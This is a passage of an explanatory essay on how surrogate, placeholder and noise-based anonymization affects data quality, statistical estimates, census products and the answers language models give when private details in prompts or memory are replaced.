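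These results don't carry over to surrogates, because FAHES relies on repetition. It checks only frequent values to see whether they are numerical outliers or plausible disguises, and no column in the tables that the team checked by hand had more than five different disguises. A sanitized phone column may contain 5,000 different fakes, each occurring once and with the same pattern as a real number. Qahtan and colleagues give the example of a child who invents a random age to open an account, and call such fakes "hard, if not impossible, to detect". They also argue that rare disguises matter little, since a few wrong values barely change an average. That is reasonable when a clerk occasionally guesses a value, but a sanitizer can replace every value in the column without using any fake twice.

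### Language models as detectors

Newer detectors use language models, which can draw on general knowledge. In *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, Plazotta and Klettke (2026) gave ten models an invented customer table and asked them to find entries that contradicted each other, such as a German customer whose phone number lacked the German country code. On average, the models found 91% of the errors when one value in a thousand was wrong, and 76% when one in ten was wrong. The strongest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are now about a year old, and current ones may do better.

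Between 70% and 90% of the errors the models missed were streets that don't exist in the stated city. The models had no such trouble matching cities to countries. A filter that picks streets and cities from separate lists makes this same mistake, so its fake addresses would often pass the check. If the filter takes the whole address from a real directory, there is no contradiction to detect.

General knowledge also helps less with unfamiliar names. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted the same errors in tables with real names and in copies with invented ones, then asked models to repair them. Some film records gave three consecutive years, and the middle one was usually right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year for 91% of the real films and 18% of films renamed with English words, although the years were the same. The results show how much the models relied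 on knowing the real names, but the study didn't test whether they could recognise the invented ones as fake.

Familiar names caused the opposite problem. When the researchers assigned a director to a well-known film, commercial models changed 68–100% of these entries towards the real credits. An explicit instruction to follow the table reduced this to 0–40%. A model might therefore correct a fake detail about a famous film, but it can't correct Margaret Ellis's warfarin dose because the real dose wasn't in its training data.

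### Too few people, or too many

Fake names can also change how many people a table seems to contain. Suppose a company replaces the names of 1,000 customers with random draws from a list of 1,000 names. The chance that a single draw misses a particular name is 1 − 1/1,000, so the chance that all 1,000 draws miss it is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 36.8%. With N names on the list and n customers, the expected number of different names is

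N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^n)

which here gives 632. On average about 368 customers have a name to themselves, and the other 632 share 264 names. A program that counts different names would report 632 customers, and one that joins tables by name would mix up their orders.

The database won't reject duplicate names, because real people share names and few designers require them to be unique. An email column usually does require unique values, so duplicate emails built from these names would cause an error. Even with a list of 100,000 names, 1,000 draws produce about five repeats on average, and the chance of no repeats is below 1%. The list must have more than about 720,000 names before avoiding all repeats is more likely than not. VTR's method of moving to another name after a collision avoids duplicates with any list that has at least as many names as there are people.

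A filter that picks new fake values for each document causes the opposite error, splitting one patient into several. Suppose Ellis has a clinic letter, a discharge summary and a prescription. The hospital's table gains three patients, Joan Whitaker, Susan Cole and Ruth Palmer, with one document each. All three have valid record numbers, and every foreign key points to an existing patient. If the clinic letter lists warfarin and the prescription is for aspirin, a program that checks each patient's record for dangerous drug combinations misses this one, because the two drugs are recorded under different patients.

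The two errors can offset each other in the patient count. If 1,000 patients have three documents each, and the filter draws a random name for each document from the same list of 1,000, the formula with n = 3,000 gives about 950 different names. An administrator who expects 1,000 patients might accept that total, although almost none of the 950 apparent patients has the three documents of one real person.

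### A Kansas farm and 300-year-old patients

MaxMind sells a database that estimates the location of an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. For 14 years, the database returned the same coordinates, 38.0000, −97.0000, for any address it could place only somewhere in the United States. Pixel Envy's *An IP Mapping Glitch Turned a Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell* quotes the journalist Kashmir Hill's report that more than 600 million addresses were assigned these default coordinates and that 5,000 companies relied on MaxMind's data.

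The coordinates pointed to the front yard of Joyce Taylor, who was 82 when Hill's article appeared in 2016. Her farm was outside the small town of Potwin, a mile from the nearest neighbour. Slashdot's *Internet Mapping Glitch Turned a Random Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell* describes visits from the FBI, tax collectors and ambulances, as well as threats from people who thought she had harmed them. Strangers searched the barn, and one left a broken toilet.

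The default location passed every ordinary check because both numbers were valid coordinates and the point was in the right country. But it was also repeated, and repeated fake values are the easiest kind to find. An isolated farm would have appeared at or near the top of a list of the most common locations in the database.

MaxMind's locations are supposed to come with an accuracy radius, which shows how large an area the device might be in. FlowingData's *when geolocation makes everyone think you stole their phone* (2019) quotes Hill on a similar case in South Africa, where mapping sites ignored the radius and displayed a family's home as an exact match. In a mailing-list discussion of the Kansas case, Slabbert, a network engineer, asked why the database didn't mark an unknown location as "unknown". Levine (2025), in *How an internet mapping glitch turned a random Kansas farm into*, recalls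 that the default moved to the middle of a nearby lake instead. A lake passes the same automatic checks as a farm, but a person looking at the map is more likely to doubt it.

The fake birth dates in the MIMIC-III hospital data are much easier to catch than Ellis's nine-year shift. They make patients over 89 appear to be about 300 years old, so a rule that limits ages to 120 rejects them. The admission dates, between 2100 and 2200, also fail a rule against future dates. Ellis's shift would pass both rules.

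An impossible value can still cause trouble even when a check catches it. An analyst who deletes every row that fails the age check removes all the hospital's oldest patients from the data. Someone who knows the convention can instead record these patients as "over 89", which is the only true information about their age that the fake value preserves.

### Fakes that belong to somebody

The Kansas coordinates did harm because somebody lived there. A surrogate can also belong to a real person, and no format check will detect this, because numbers in use look the same as unused ones. The chance that a random number belongs to someone equals the share of possible numbers already in use. If half the phone numbers in an area are assigned, about half the random fakes for that area will reach somebody, unless the filter uses numbers reserved for fiction.

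Even an obvious code for missing data can match a real value. The Analysis Factor's *Issues in Coding Missing Values* describes Joseph Tartaro, who chose NULL as his California licence plate as a joke. When an officer forgot to enter a plate number, the computer recorded it as missing, and Tartaro received fines meant for other drivers.

The same thing can happen within one company. Suppose it has 100,000 customers with random six-digit account numbers and encrypts each number into another six-digit number. One in ten of the million possible numbers belongs to a customer, so about 10,000 of the fakes match another customer's real account. This does no harm while every table uses the encrypted numbers. But if an employee types one of the fakes into a billing system that still uses the originals, there is a 10% chance of opening another customer's account. Otherwise, the system reports that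 no such account exists, which is safer.

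## What unmarked replacement does to statistical results

Fake values can leave a column's average almost unchanged and still mislead an analyst. Suppose the annual cost of a hospital patient's drugs rises by £10 with each year of age. A filter then replaces a random fifth of the ages with ages drawn from the hospital's own patient list. The average and spread of the ages hardly change, but an analyst who calculates how cost rises with age gets about £8 per year of age instead of £10.

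### Why the slope shrinks

Let X be a patient's real age, X′ the age in the table, Y the yearly cost and p the share of ages that the filter replaces. Each fake age comes from the same distribution as the real ones, so X′ has the same mean and variance as X. But a fake age has no connection with the cost on the same row. Those rows add nothing to the covariance, which measures how far two variables rise and fall together:

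Cov(X′, Y) = (1 − p) × Cov(X, Y) + p × 0

A regression slope is this covariance divided by the variance of age. The variance hasn't changed, so

estimated slope = (1 − p) × true slope = 0.8 × £10 = £8

Comparing two groups of patients gives the same answer. Four in five patients listed as 60 really are 60, four in five listed as 50 really are 50, and the rest of each group is a random mix of all patients. The real difference in average cost between the two ages is £100, but the random mix costs the same on average in both groups, so the groups differ by only £80, or £8 per year of age instead of £10. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

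Some filters add a random amount to each value instead. If X′ = X + U, where U averages zero and is unrelated to age or cost, the covariance stays the same but the variance grows:

estimated slope = true slope × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

Adding noise with a quarter of the variance of age also lowers the slope to £8 (10 / 1.25). If the filter changes only the costs, added noise averages out and the slope stays at £10, with a wider margin of error. Giving a fifth of patients somebody else's cost still lowers the slope to £8.

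| What the filter does | Variance of the changed column | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 20% of ages | Unchanged | £8 |
| Replaces 20% of costs | Unchanged | £8 |
| Replaces 20% of each, independently | Unchanged | £6.40 |
| Replaces every age | Unchanged | £0 |
| Adds noise to ages, with a quarter of their variance | Up 25% | £8 |
| Adds noise to costs, with a quarter of their variance | Up 25% | £10 |

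The averages stay the same in every row. Sanitizers often replace a whole column, so the £0 row may be the most common case in practice.

The replacement formula applies to surrogates drawn at random and to values copied from other people's records, assuming the fakes have the same distribution as the real values. If the real ages average 50 with a standard deviation of 20 years, and the fakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the column becomes more spread out and the slope falls further, to about £6.60. Mapping categories consistently does not cause this distortion. If every patient of Dr Shah becomes a patient of Dr Cole, a comparison between doctors gives the same result under different names.

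The noise formula applies when a filter moves a value by a random amount, such as an age changed by a few years or a rare animal's location shifted by some miles. It also applies to date shifting when the calendar date itself matters. Suppose visits fall evenly over ten years and the cost of a visit rises by £10 a year. If each patient's dates move by up to 4,000 days in either direction, the range VTR uses, the variance of the shifts is nearly five times that of the true dates, and the estimated rise drops to about £1.70 a year. With shifts of at most 45 days, the estimate stays within a penny of £10.

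These errors can also make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose older patients are more likely to take warfarin, and an analyst compares the costs of patients with and without it after adjusting for age. If a fifth of the ages are fake, the adjustment removes only part of the cost difference due to age, and the rest looks like an effect of the drug.

An analyst who knows p can divide £8 by 0.8 and recover £10. An analyst who doesn't know p can't use the mean, variance and slope to tell the data from real data with a true slope of £8, because all three would be the same. Checking the make-up of the population may not reveal the replacement either. *Demonstrating the robustness of population surveillance data*, a 2008 simulation with records from Butajira in Ethiopia, reports very little change in the age and sex profile after researchers randomised the sex of 10% of people.

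The economists Abowd and Schmutte (2015) call a privacy edit ignorable if researchers can treat the published data as the original without spoiling their analysis. Whether it is ignorable depends on the analysis as well as the edit. In the hospital example, the fake ages are ignorable for the average age but not for the slope. Abowd and Schmutte complained that most statistical agencies kept the critical parameters of their methods secret, so researchers couldn't correct for the edits.

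### Borrowed earnings in the Current Population Survey

Economists have measured this effect in data where values were replaced for reasons other than privacy. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. Many workers don't report their earnings, and the Census Bureau fills each gap with the earnings of a "donor", a worker with similar characteristics who did answer. *Match Bias in Wage Gap Estimates Due to Earnings Imputation* (Hirsch and Schumacher, 2004) reports that about 30% of workers had earnings imputed this way.

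The Bureau didn't match donors on union membership, so it often assigned a non-member's pay to union members who declined to answer, and a member's pay to some non-members. Both errors narrow the measured pay gap between the two groups, an effect Hirsch and Schumacher call match bias.

Suppose the true gap is G, a share a of union members have non-members' earnings, and a share b of non-members have members' earnings. The union average falls by aG and the non-union average rises by bG, so

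measured gap = G × (1 − a − b)

If 30% of each group have imputed earnings and one donor in ten belongs to a union, then a is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and b is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Their sum is 0.30, the share imputed, and it would be the same with any proportion of union donors, so the replacement formula applies with p = 0.3. A true gap of 20% would appear as 14%. Hirsch and Schumacher found that the usual estimates understated the union wage gap by about five percentage points in the most recent years of their study, which ended in 2001.

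Researchers could measure the bias because the Current Population Survey flags imputed earnings. They can drop the flagged workers and analyze only people who reported their own pay. The remaining sample may no longer resemble the workforce, for instance if highly paid people refuse to answer more often. Reweighting can correct for this by counting workers from the depleted groups more heavily. *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey* (Bollinger and Hirsch, 2005) compares dropping the flagged workers, dropping them and reweighting the rest, and keeping everyone but correcting the results with a formula. The formula assumes that people who didn't answer earn the same on average as similar people who did.

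Bollinger and Hirsch also found bias in characteristics that the Bureau matched only roughly. If the donor can be anyone in a broad "high education" group, a worker with a doctorate may be assigned the earnings of someone with a bachelor's degree. Earnings then rise too slowly with schooling within each group and jump too sharply between groups. Earnings by age show the same pattern.

The same reasoning applies to a sanitizer that matches its fakes to only some fields. SynthoHive's fake phone numbers match the customer's country but not the customer's income, so any link between area code and income would disappear.

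### Wrong ages in the census files

The Census Bureau also publishes files of individual records, called public-use microdata samples, for researchers who need more than printed tables. To protect privacy, it removes names, leaves out detailed locations and sometimes alters values before release. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) showed that the Bureau had misapplied one of these procedures and corrupted the records of people aged 65 and over for years.

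They found the error by adding up the people in the files and comparing the totals with the Bureau's published tables, which came from larger and more complete data. In the main file from the 2000 census, the totals for every age up to 64 were within 1.5% of the tables, but from 65 they diverged. The paper gives the largest differences as about 15%, but in its own example, the file's estimate of 895,052 women aged 65 is 17% below the published count of 1,079,328. The file also had too many women in their early 70s and 80s, and too many men aged 65.

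The same pattern appeared from 2003 to 2006 in the American Community Survey (ACS), the Bureau's large yearly household survey. The files for 2003 and 2004 contained more men than women at ages 65 and 66, but the published tables showed about 87 men for every 100 women. Women usually outnumber men at that age.

The CPS was harder to check because the Bureau published no population totals for it, so the researchers compared its ratio of men to women with the ratio in the published ACS tables. At ages 62 to 64, the two surveys agreed within the CPS's margin of error. At 65 and 66, they agreed until 2003, but in most years from 2004 the difference was too large to be due to chance.

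Researchers who used the files to study retirement would have reached wrong conclusions. The 2000 census file understated how many people in their late 60s were working or looking for work, and overstated how many women over 70 and men over 75 were, probably because some of the people listed as 70-year-old women were really in their 60s, or were men. These errors made the decline in work with age look more gradual than it was, as expected from the replacement formula.

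But the Bureau hadn't chosen the altered records at random. In the 2006 ACS file, unusually few of the women still listed as 65 were married, and unusually many of those listed as 68 were. In the unaffected 2007 file, the marriage rate fell steadily with age. The women still listed as 65 were not typical of women that age, so dividing by 1 − p wouldn't have corrected the results even if the Bureau had published p.

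The error was detectable because the totals were wrong. A procedure that swapped ages between people and kept every total correct would have passed this comparison, even though some records would have had the wrong age. Even with the wrong totals, nobody documented the problem until late 2008, after thousands of researchers had used the files.

The Bureau never told the researchers which technique had failed, saying that details could weaken the technique. A secondhand account, the Rose Institute's *Errors in Census Data?*, describes a programming error in a procedure that changes some people's ages and adjusts others to compensate.

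### How the Bureau responded

After Alexander and colleagues reported the problem, the Bureau added a note to the 2000 census documentation in October 2008 and one to the ACS documentation in April 2009. The census note warned of "some abnormal ratios" of men to women, which could suggest that only studies of sex ratios were at risk. In the same note, the Bureau ruled out releasing corrected data because that might expose people's identities.

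The Bureau later changed its mind for some of the files:

| Data | Files with errors | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 census | 1% and 5% samples | New ages in December 2010 |
| ACS | 2003–2006, and the combined 2005–2007 file | New ages for 2006 in December 2009, and for the rest in December 2010 |
| CPS yearly supplement | 2004–2009 according to Alexander and colleagues, 2003–2010 according to the Bureau | None for the existing files |

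The corrected ages probably aren't the true ones. IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that redistributes census data, noticed that almost every age from 65 up had changed. Its *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* concludes that the Bureau had probably imputed the new values or generated them synthetically. IPUMS therefore flags the age of everyone 65 and over as "allocated," so researchers can tell which ages are substitutes, and keeps the old ages in a separate column.

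In March 2010 the Census Bureau (2010) told users of its local employment statistics that the errors affected only the public files, not the confidential data behind them. In the Current Population Survey (CPS), however, the altered ages had also entered the internal files the Bureau uses for its reports, according to a Bureau notice summarised in IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files*. The Bureau had started changing ages in the survey in August 2002.

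The Census Bureau decided against reissuing the 147 CPS files because the effect on income and poverty figures was small. For 2008, it found three statistically significant differences in income, all overstatements of men's average earnings in particular age and ethnic groups. It also found six in poverty rates, three too high and three too low, all among people aged 65 to 74. These errors may matter little to somebody who needs the poverty rate of older Americans as a whole, but they are more of a concern for a study of the years around retirement. Researchers who need the real ages can apply to use them in the Bureau's secure data centres.

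Alexander and colleagues had suggested that the Bureau issue new statistical weights, giving a weight of zero to every affected household and to some unaffected ones as cover. Researchers could then calculate correct figures from the remaining households without learning exactly which records the Bureau had changed.

While planning the 2000 files, the Bureau considered publishing less detail on ages above 65. Researchers objected, and one wrote that grouping the ages "would be disastrous" for studies of the very old. The Bureau kept single years of age. Alexander and colleagues then had to advise researchers to put everyone over 65 into one group, because the data were accurate only at that level.

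### Noise with published settings in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau chose a method whose effects outsiders could calculate. Abowd, who had criticised agencies' secrecy in 2015, led the change as the Bureau's chief scientist. The method relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what is published. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy-loss parameter.

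A simple way to meet this limit for a single count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. With ε = 1, the published count is typically off by one or two people, and with ε = 0.1 by ten or more. The Bureau's system was more elaborate but had the same kind of setting, with higher values giving more accuracy and less protection. The JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called it an "adjustable knob" in a report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

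*Will New Privacy Changes Protect Census Data or Make Things Worse* (The Markup, 2021) explains that differential privacy gives users enough information to calculate the margin of error from the noise, which the Census Bureau's earlier techniques didn't. Suppose an analyst uses neighbourhood counts to predict something else and gets a slope of 8. If the published counts have a variance of 125 and the noise accounts for 25 of it, the true counts have a variance of 100. The noise therefore shrinks the slope by a factor of 100/125, or 0.8, and dividing 8 by 0.8 recovers the true slope of 10. For the main census tables this correction is only approximate, because the Bureau also adjusted the noisy counts to remove negative numbers and make the parts add up to their totals.

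No correction can recover the true count for one small place. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house in Washington that is the only one on its block. The census tables gave the block 14 residents, nine of whom didn't exist. Such errors matter much less over larger areas because they partly cancel. If 100 blocks have 20 residents each, and each count has independent noise with a standard deviation of five, the typical error is 25% for one block but 2.5% for the total.

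Critics argued that many users need accurate figures for small places. WHYY's *Researchers question Census Bureau's new approach to privacy* quotes Steven Ruggles, a demographer at Minnesota, calling the new standard "radically more conservative" than earlier ones. Slow Boring's *Privacy concerns are breaking the Census* quotes a warning in a study of voting districts about a "likely violation" of the rule that each person's vote should count equally. Alabama sued to stop the method after early tests alarmed data users, but the case was dropped, and states drew their districts with the noisy data. The state totals that determine seats in Congress contained no added noise, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports.

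The Bureau replied that its older methods no longer worked. Its staff had used the 2010 tables to reconstruct individual records, matched them with other public data and inferred the identities of 52 million Americans. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues later rebuilt each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from only 34 published tables. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could verify from published data alone that every reconstructed record was correct.

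The National Academies' outside review, *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), supported the aim of protecting people from modern matching techniques, but found that the new system had substantially delayed publication, reduced the amount of data available and impaired the quality of some of it.

### The ban on noise in 2026

The Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, has since ended the policy. Its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June, forbids noise in any statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) extends the ban to synthetic data and to swapping values between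 records.

Readers can tell when either permitted method has been used, but not when an age has been changed. However, the order treats secret changes, like those in the old age data, the same way as the 2020 noise, whose size users could calculate.

At a statistics conference in August, Bureau leaders defended the ban as a way to maintain trust, because noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that they offered anecdotes but no solid research. Several audience members accepted that the department could put accuracy first but objected to it choosing the statistical method.

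Small places are likely to lose detail. Jarosz, who is also vice president of an association of data users, told NPR that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish figures for counties with a few hundred residents. Abowd expected most political mapmakers to find the coarser data unusable. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, gave no count of people old enough to vote, and covered individual blocks only in some areas.

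The order has also disrupted the ACS. In August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results indefinitely, then told journalists they were scheduled for 29 October (Census Bureau, 2026). On 4 December it set January 2027 as the target for the estimates that combine 2021 to 2025 (Census Bureau, 2026). These will mix four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. The first five-year release with no added noise will cover the period ending in 2029. Until then, an analyst who compares releases could mistake the change of method for a change in the population. Alexander and colleagues gave the same warning about comparing the 2000 census files with those from 2010.

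## How language models use replaced values

A few fake values in a large table barely change an average, but a single one can make a language model give a wrong answer, depending on the request. An invented name in a draft letter does no harm if the user signs the letter with the real name, but every calculation that uses an invented dose will be wrong.

### Removing a detail or replacing it

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared removal with replacement on 384 prompts. The prompts came from a collection of real chatbot requests and requests to which the researchers had added invented personal details. Each contained exactly five sensitive statements, so that differences in the results wouldn't simply reflect how much each user had disclosed.

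The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the prompts, removing a sensitive statement in one version and replacing it with something of the same type in another. Its instructions were to use a realistic alternative that didn't look like a placeholder, so nothing marked the substitutes as fake. Some may have been vaguer than the original rather than false, because one suggestion in the instructions was to replace an exact date with a general period.

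Gemini then answered the original and the edited prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. For each edit, the researchers calculated the change in score,

ΔR = score with the edited prompt − score with the original prompt

and then compared the two kinds of edit:

D = ΔR(removal) − ΔR(replacement)

A positive D means that removal did less damage.

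D was highest, at 14.04, for health details in task execution, the researchers' term for jobs such as writing code, formatting a text or planning a route. Removing the health detail raised the score by 0.19, so replacing it must have lowered the score by 13.85. According to Liu and colleagues, the fake detail acted as a false premise, so the model tailored its solution to an illness the user didn't have, whereas without any health detail it simply did the job.

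Replacement did slightly better than removal in personal conversation. Removing a health detail lowered the score by 5.78 points and replacing it lowered the score by 4.14, a difference of 1.64. Someone who mentions an illness while looking for support can get a sympathetic reply even if the filter has replaced it with a different one. Replacement also did better by 1.33 points for financial details in problem solving, where a made-up figure let the model demonstrate the calculation. The user can learn the method from such an answer but shouldn't rely on the total.

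Removing details can also hurt performance. For example, a model can't plan a family's holiday well if the prompt leaves out who is going. When the researchers removed details about family, friends or colleagues from task-execution prompts, the score fell by 14.25 points, slightly more than it did with fake health details.

### What the reward score can show

Reward scores have no natural unit, so readers can't tell from a 14-point drop how many answers became wrong. The reward model has no list of correct answers, and it may give a fluent mistake a higher score than a cautious reply.

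The result also depends on whether the reward model was given the original prompt or the edited one, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. If it was given the original, an answer about the fake illness would look irrelevant and score lower. If it was given the edited prompt, the same answer would seem to fit, and the score would understate the damage. The large loss for health details makes it more likely that the model was given the original. In that case, the test may overstate the harm from fake names, because many filters put the real values back into the answer, and the test scored answers without this step.

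The largest effects may be based on very few examples. The 384 prompts contained 1,920 sensitive statements, covering six purposes and seven kinds of information. In the researchers' full collection, about 3% of statements concerned health and 18% of prompts were for task execution. If the 384 prompts had the same mix, the figure of 14.04 would be based on only about ten statements. The researchers give no margin of error.

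Another of their results suggests that the scores are noisy. In task execution, the effect of removing social details and personal interests together was 47.8 points better than the sum of the two separate effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing unrelated details helps the model focus, but a few extreme scores could produce the same result.

There is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Bao and colleagues asked models questions with known answers about patients' age groups, and replacing the ages with random ones harmed the answers more than replacing them with asterisks.

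Liu and colleagues used their findings to build a filter, Veilmind-4B, that decides whether to keep, remove or replace each detail according to the request. Under its guidelines, most replacements are less specific but still true descriptions, rather than surrogates. For example, an exact age becomes "middle-aged", and a sum of money becomes "a certain amount".

In a test of the filter on 200 prompts, another language model judged the answers. In the setting that favours privacy, 66% of the answers were at least as good as those to the original prompts, and 40.5% of the sensitive statements stayed in the prompt. In the setting that favours useful answers, the figures were 87% and 72.8%. Much of the improvement in the answers probably came from hiding fewer sensitive statements.

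### Evidence in favour of surrogates

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) reports that prompts stay closer to the original when identifiers are replaced with surrogates rather than placeholders. The paper's filter, also called SurrogateShield, replaces names, numbers and other identifiers before a prompt leaves the user's device. Jathanna tested it on 1,123 synthetic prompts and used Microsoft's Presidio to make versions with placeholders such as [PERSON] for comparison. The surrogate versions scored 94.85% for similarity to the original prompts, and the placeholder versions scored 81.59%.

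The measure was BERTScore, which represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and matches the most similar words in two texts. "Ashley Wise" fills much the same role in a sentence as "Sarah Mitchell", so it lowers the score less than [PERSON], which is an unusual word. But the test only compared the original prompts with the altered ones. It didn't examine the model's answers, which Jathanna leaves to future work. A prompt that gives a warfarin dose of 5 mg instead of 3 mg would score as almost identical to the original.

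Jathanna also asked a language model to recover the 196 original sensitive values from 100 of the prompts. The model recovered three from the placeholder versions and none from the surrogate versions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), a test that did examine answers, had mixed results. The researchers wrote 3,427 questions about police reports, consumer complaints and hospital discharge notes. Answering them required both a table's columns and the free text beside it, for example to count the complaints from one year that described a particular event. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B redacted records, then the same records with the gaps filled in, and tried seven ways of prompting the model or combining it with database queries.

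| Records | Average change in score after filling the gaps | What filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports | +7.6 points | Surrogates or, in some cases, possibly the original text |
| Hospital notes | +3.7 points | Surrogates |
| Consumer complaints | −5.5 points | Surrogates |

Scores rose in 12 of the 21 combinations of record type and method, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The average gain was largest for the police reports, though some of it may be due to real values. For the complaints, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that plausible new names and details distracted the model.

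Bao and colleagues had two people inspect 197 replacements by the commercial filter and found that 23% were defective. Some still contained rows of x's, some were malformed, and 12 didn't fit the surrounding text. A model given a prompt with defective replacements may have to deal with contradictions as well as false facts.

### Which fakes change the answer

Suppose Margaret Ellis asks a chatbot for help in August 2026, and a filter on her computer inserts the surrogates from the example record:

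| Request | Value the model sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter to move an appointment | Joan Whitaker instead of Margaret Ellis | The letter is fine once the filter puts her name back |
| Find a pharmacy near my postcode | BS6 7TN instead of LS8 2QX | A list of pharmacies in Bristol, although she lives in Leeds |
| When do I turn 70? | Born 2 February 1952 instead of 14 March 1961 | February 2022 instead of March 2031 |
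| How many 1 mg warfarin tablets do I need for 28 days? | 5 mg a day instead of 3 mg | 140 tablets instead of 84 |

The name is harmless because the model only copies it. The other answers depend on the fake values, so swapping the originals back doesn't correct them. In the last row, the filter can turn "5 mg" back into "3 mg" but has no record of the 140, which the model calculated. Ellis would read that she needs 140 tablets at 3 mg a day. The mistake is harder to notice because her real dose appears beside the wrong total.

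If x is the real value and s is the surrogate, replacement is safe for a given request when

restore(answer based on s) = answer based on x

where "restore" means changing s back to x wherever it appears. The condition usually holds for names in letters, translations and summaries. It usually fails when the model calculates with the value, compares it with a threshold or looks something up. The same birth date can therefore be harmless on a form and harmful in a question about age.

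When a user asks for nearby restaurants or pharmacies, SurrogateShield changes only the house number in the user's address, by two to eight, because a random address would make the answer useless. This reveals the neighbourhood. If the prompt mentions a sensitive subject such as abortion or domestic violence, the filter replaces the whole address, so a woman looking for a shelter may get directions for the wrong town.

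The filter also treats words that reveal gender as identifying, because a birth date, postcode and gender together can single out most Americans. Its list of substitutes includes both "male" and "she/her". Replacing a person's gender would rarely affect a covering letter, but it could make the answer to a medical question wrong.

### Placeholders that keep names apart

Typed placeholders avoid false premises but remove facts that the model may need. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this loss on five older models, using 6,210 questions from eleven standard tests. The filter replaced London with <LOC>-1 throughout a prompt and Berlin with <LOC>-2. The researchers put the original values back into the answers before marking them.

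The average score fell by 6.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest models, and by 2.3 for Teuken-7B, the weakest. The stronger models may have relied more on prior knowledge about the names, although a weak model's score also has less room to fall.

The researchers then compared several methods on GPT-4o mini. One of the tests, MuSR, consists of long stories that require several steps of reasoning:

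| Text the model saw | Score on MuSR |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 (0.70 in the main experiment) |
| Numbered placeholders, such as <LOC>-1 | 0.70 |
| Categories without numbers, such as [CITY] | 0.58 |
| Redaction, such as [REDACTED] | 0.52 |

The average MuSR prompt contains 67 mentions of about nine different people, places or things, and numbered placeholders let the model tell them apart without realistic names. Random strings such as "Xj92Lp" did about as well as numbered placeholders, or slightly worse, when the same string always replaced the same name. The comparison with [REDACTED] overstates the harm to reasoning, because nobody can turn [REDACTED] back into a particular name, so even a well-reasoned answer may be marked wrong.

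With numbered placeholders, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, a test in which models answer questions from retrieved documents. The filter replaced far more than private details. The average RGB prompt contained 35 different names or values for it to hide. In a question about solar eclipses from another test, it replaced the words "Earth" and "Sun", and the model chose the wrong answer.

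Visible placeholders don't guarantee a cautious answer. One question gave the euro's price as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asked what had happened. After a filter replaced both prices with placeholders, it was impossible to tell whether the euro had risen or fallen, but the model answered that it had fallen. If the filter had instead inserted fake prices of $1.52 and $1.18, the model would have reached the same wrong answer by correct reasoning, and a reader of the prompt would have had no reason to doubt it.

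Deußer and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini that the prompt was anonymized and might lack context, but neither a short nor a long notice noticeably improved its scores. A notice can't restore a missing price, though the one in the VTR trial did reduce refusals.

The marking in this study wasn't always reliable. In one medical example, the paper counts the model's choice of A as correct although its own answer key gives C. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little, but marking errors are unlikely to explain the large drop on RGB. In the same medical example, the filter replaced "his wife" with an invented name, "Azalea Kahler", although the original text hadn't named her.

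### Replaced values in an agent's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how different replacements affect this kind of memory. They wrote long conversations for 40 invented users and asked 615 questions about them, some of which required the assistant to combine facts or notice that one had changed. Three memory systems stored the conversations, and GPT-4.1 answered the questions.

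| What the memory system stored | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Typed placeholders, such as <EMAIL_1> | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| Untyped placeholders, such as <Mask_1> | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Asterisks | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

Typed placeholders lowered scores by about one point. The user's device kept the original values in a mapping table and put them back into the answers, so the memory system only had to find the right placeholder. The type made this easier, because a system searching for an email address is more likely to find <EMAIL_1> than <Mask_1>.

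Asterisks did much worse partly because the device couldn't restore them. If a user asks for a saved phone number and the memory contains only asterisks, the assistant can't give the right answer, however well it searches. The four-to-five-point gap between typed and untyped placeholders is a fairer measure of what the label adds, because the device restored both.

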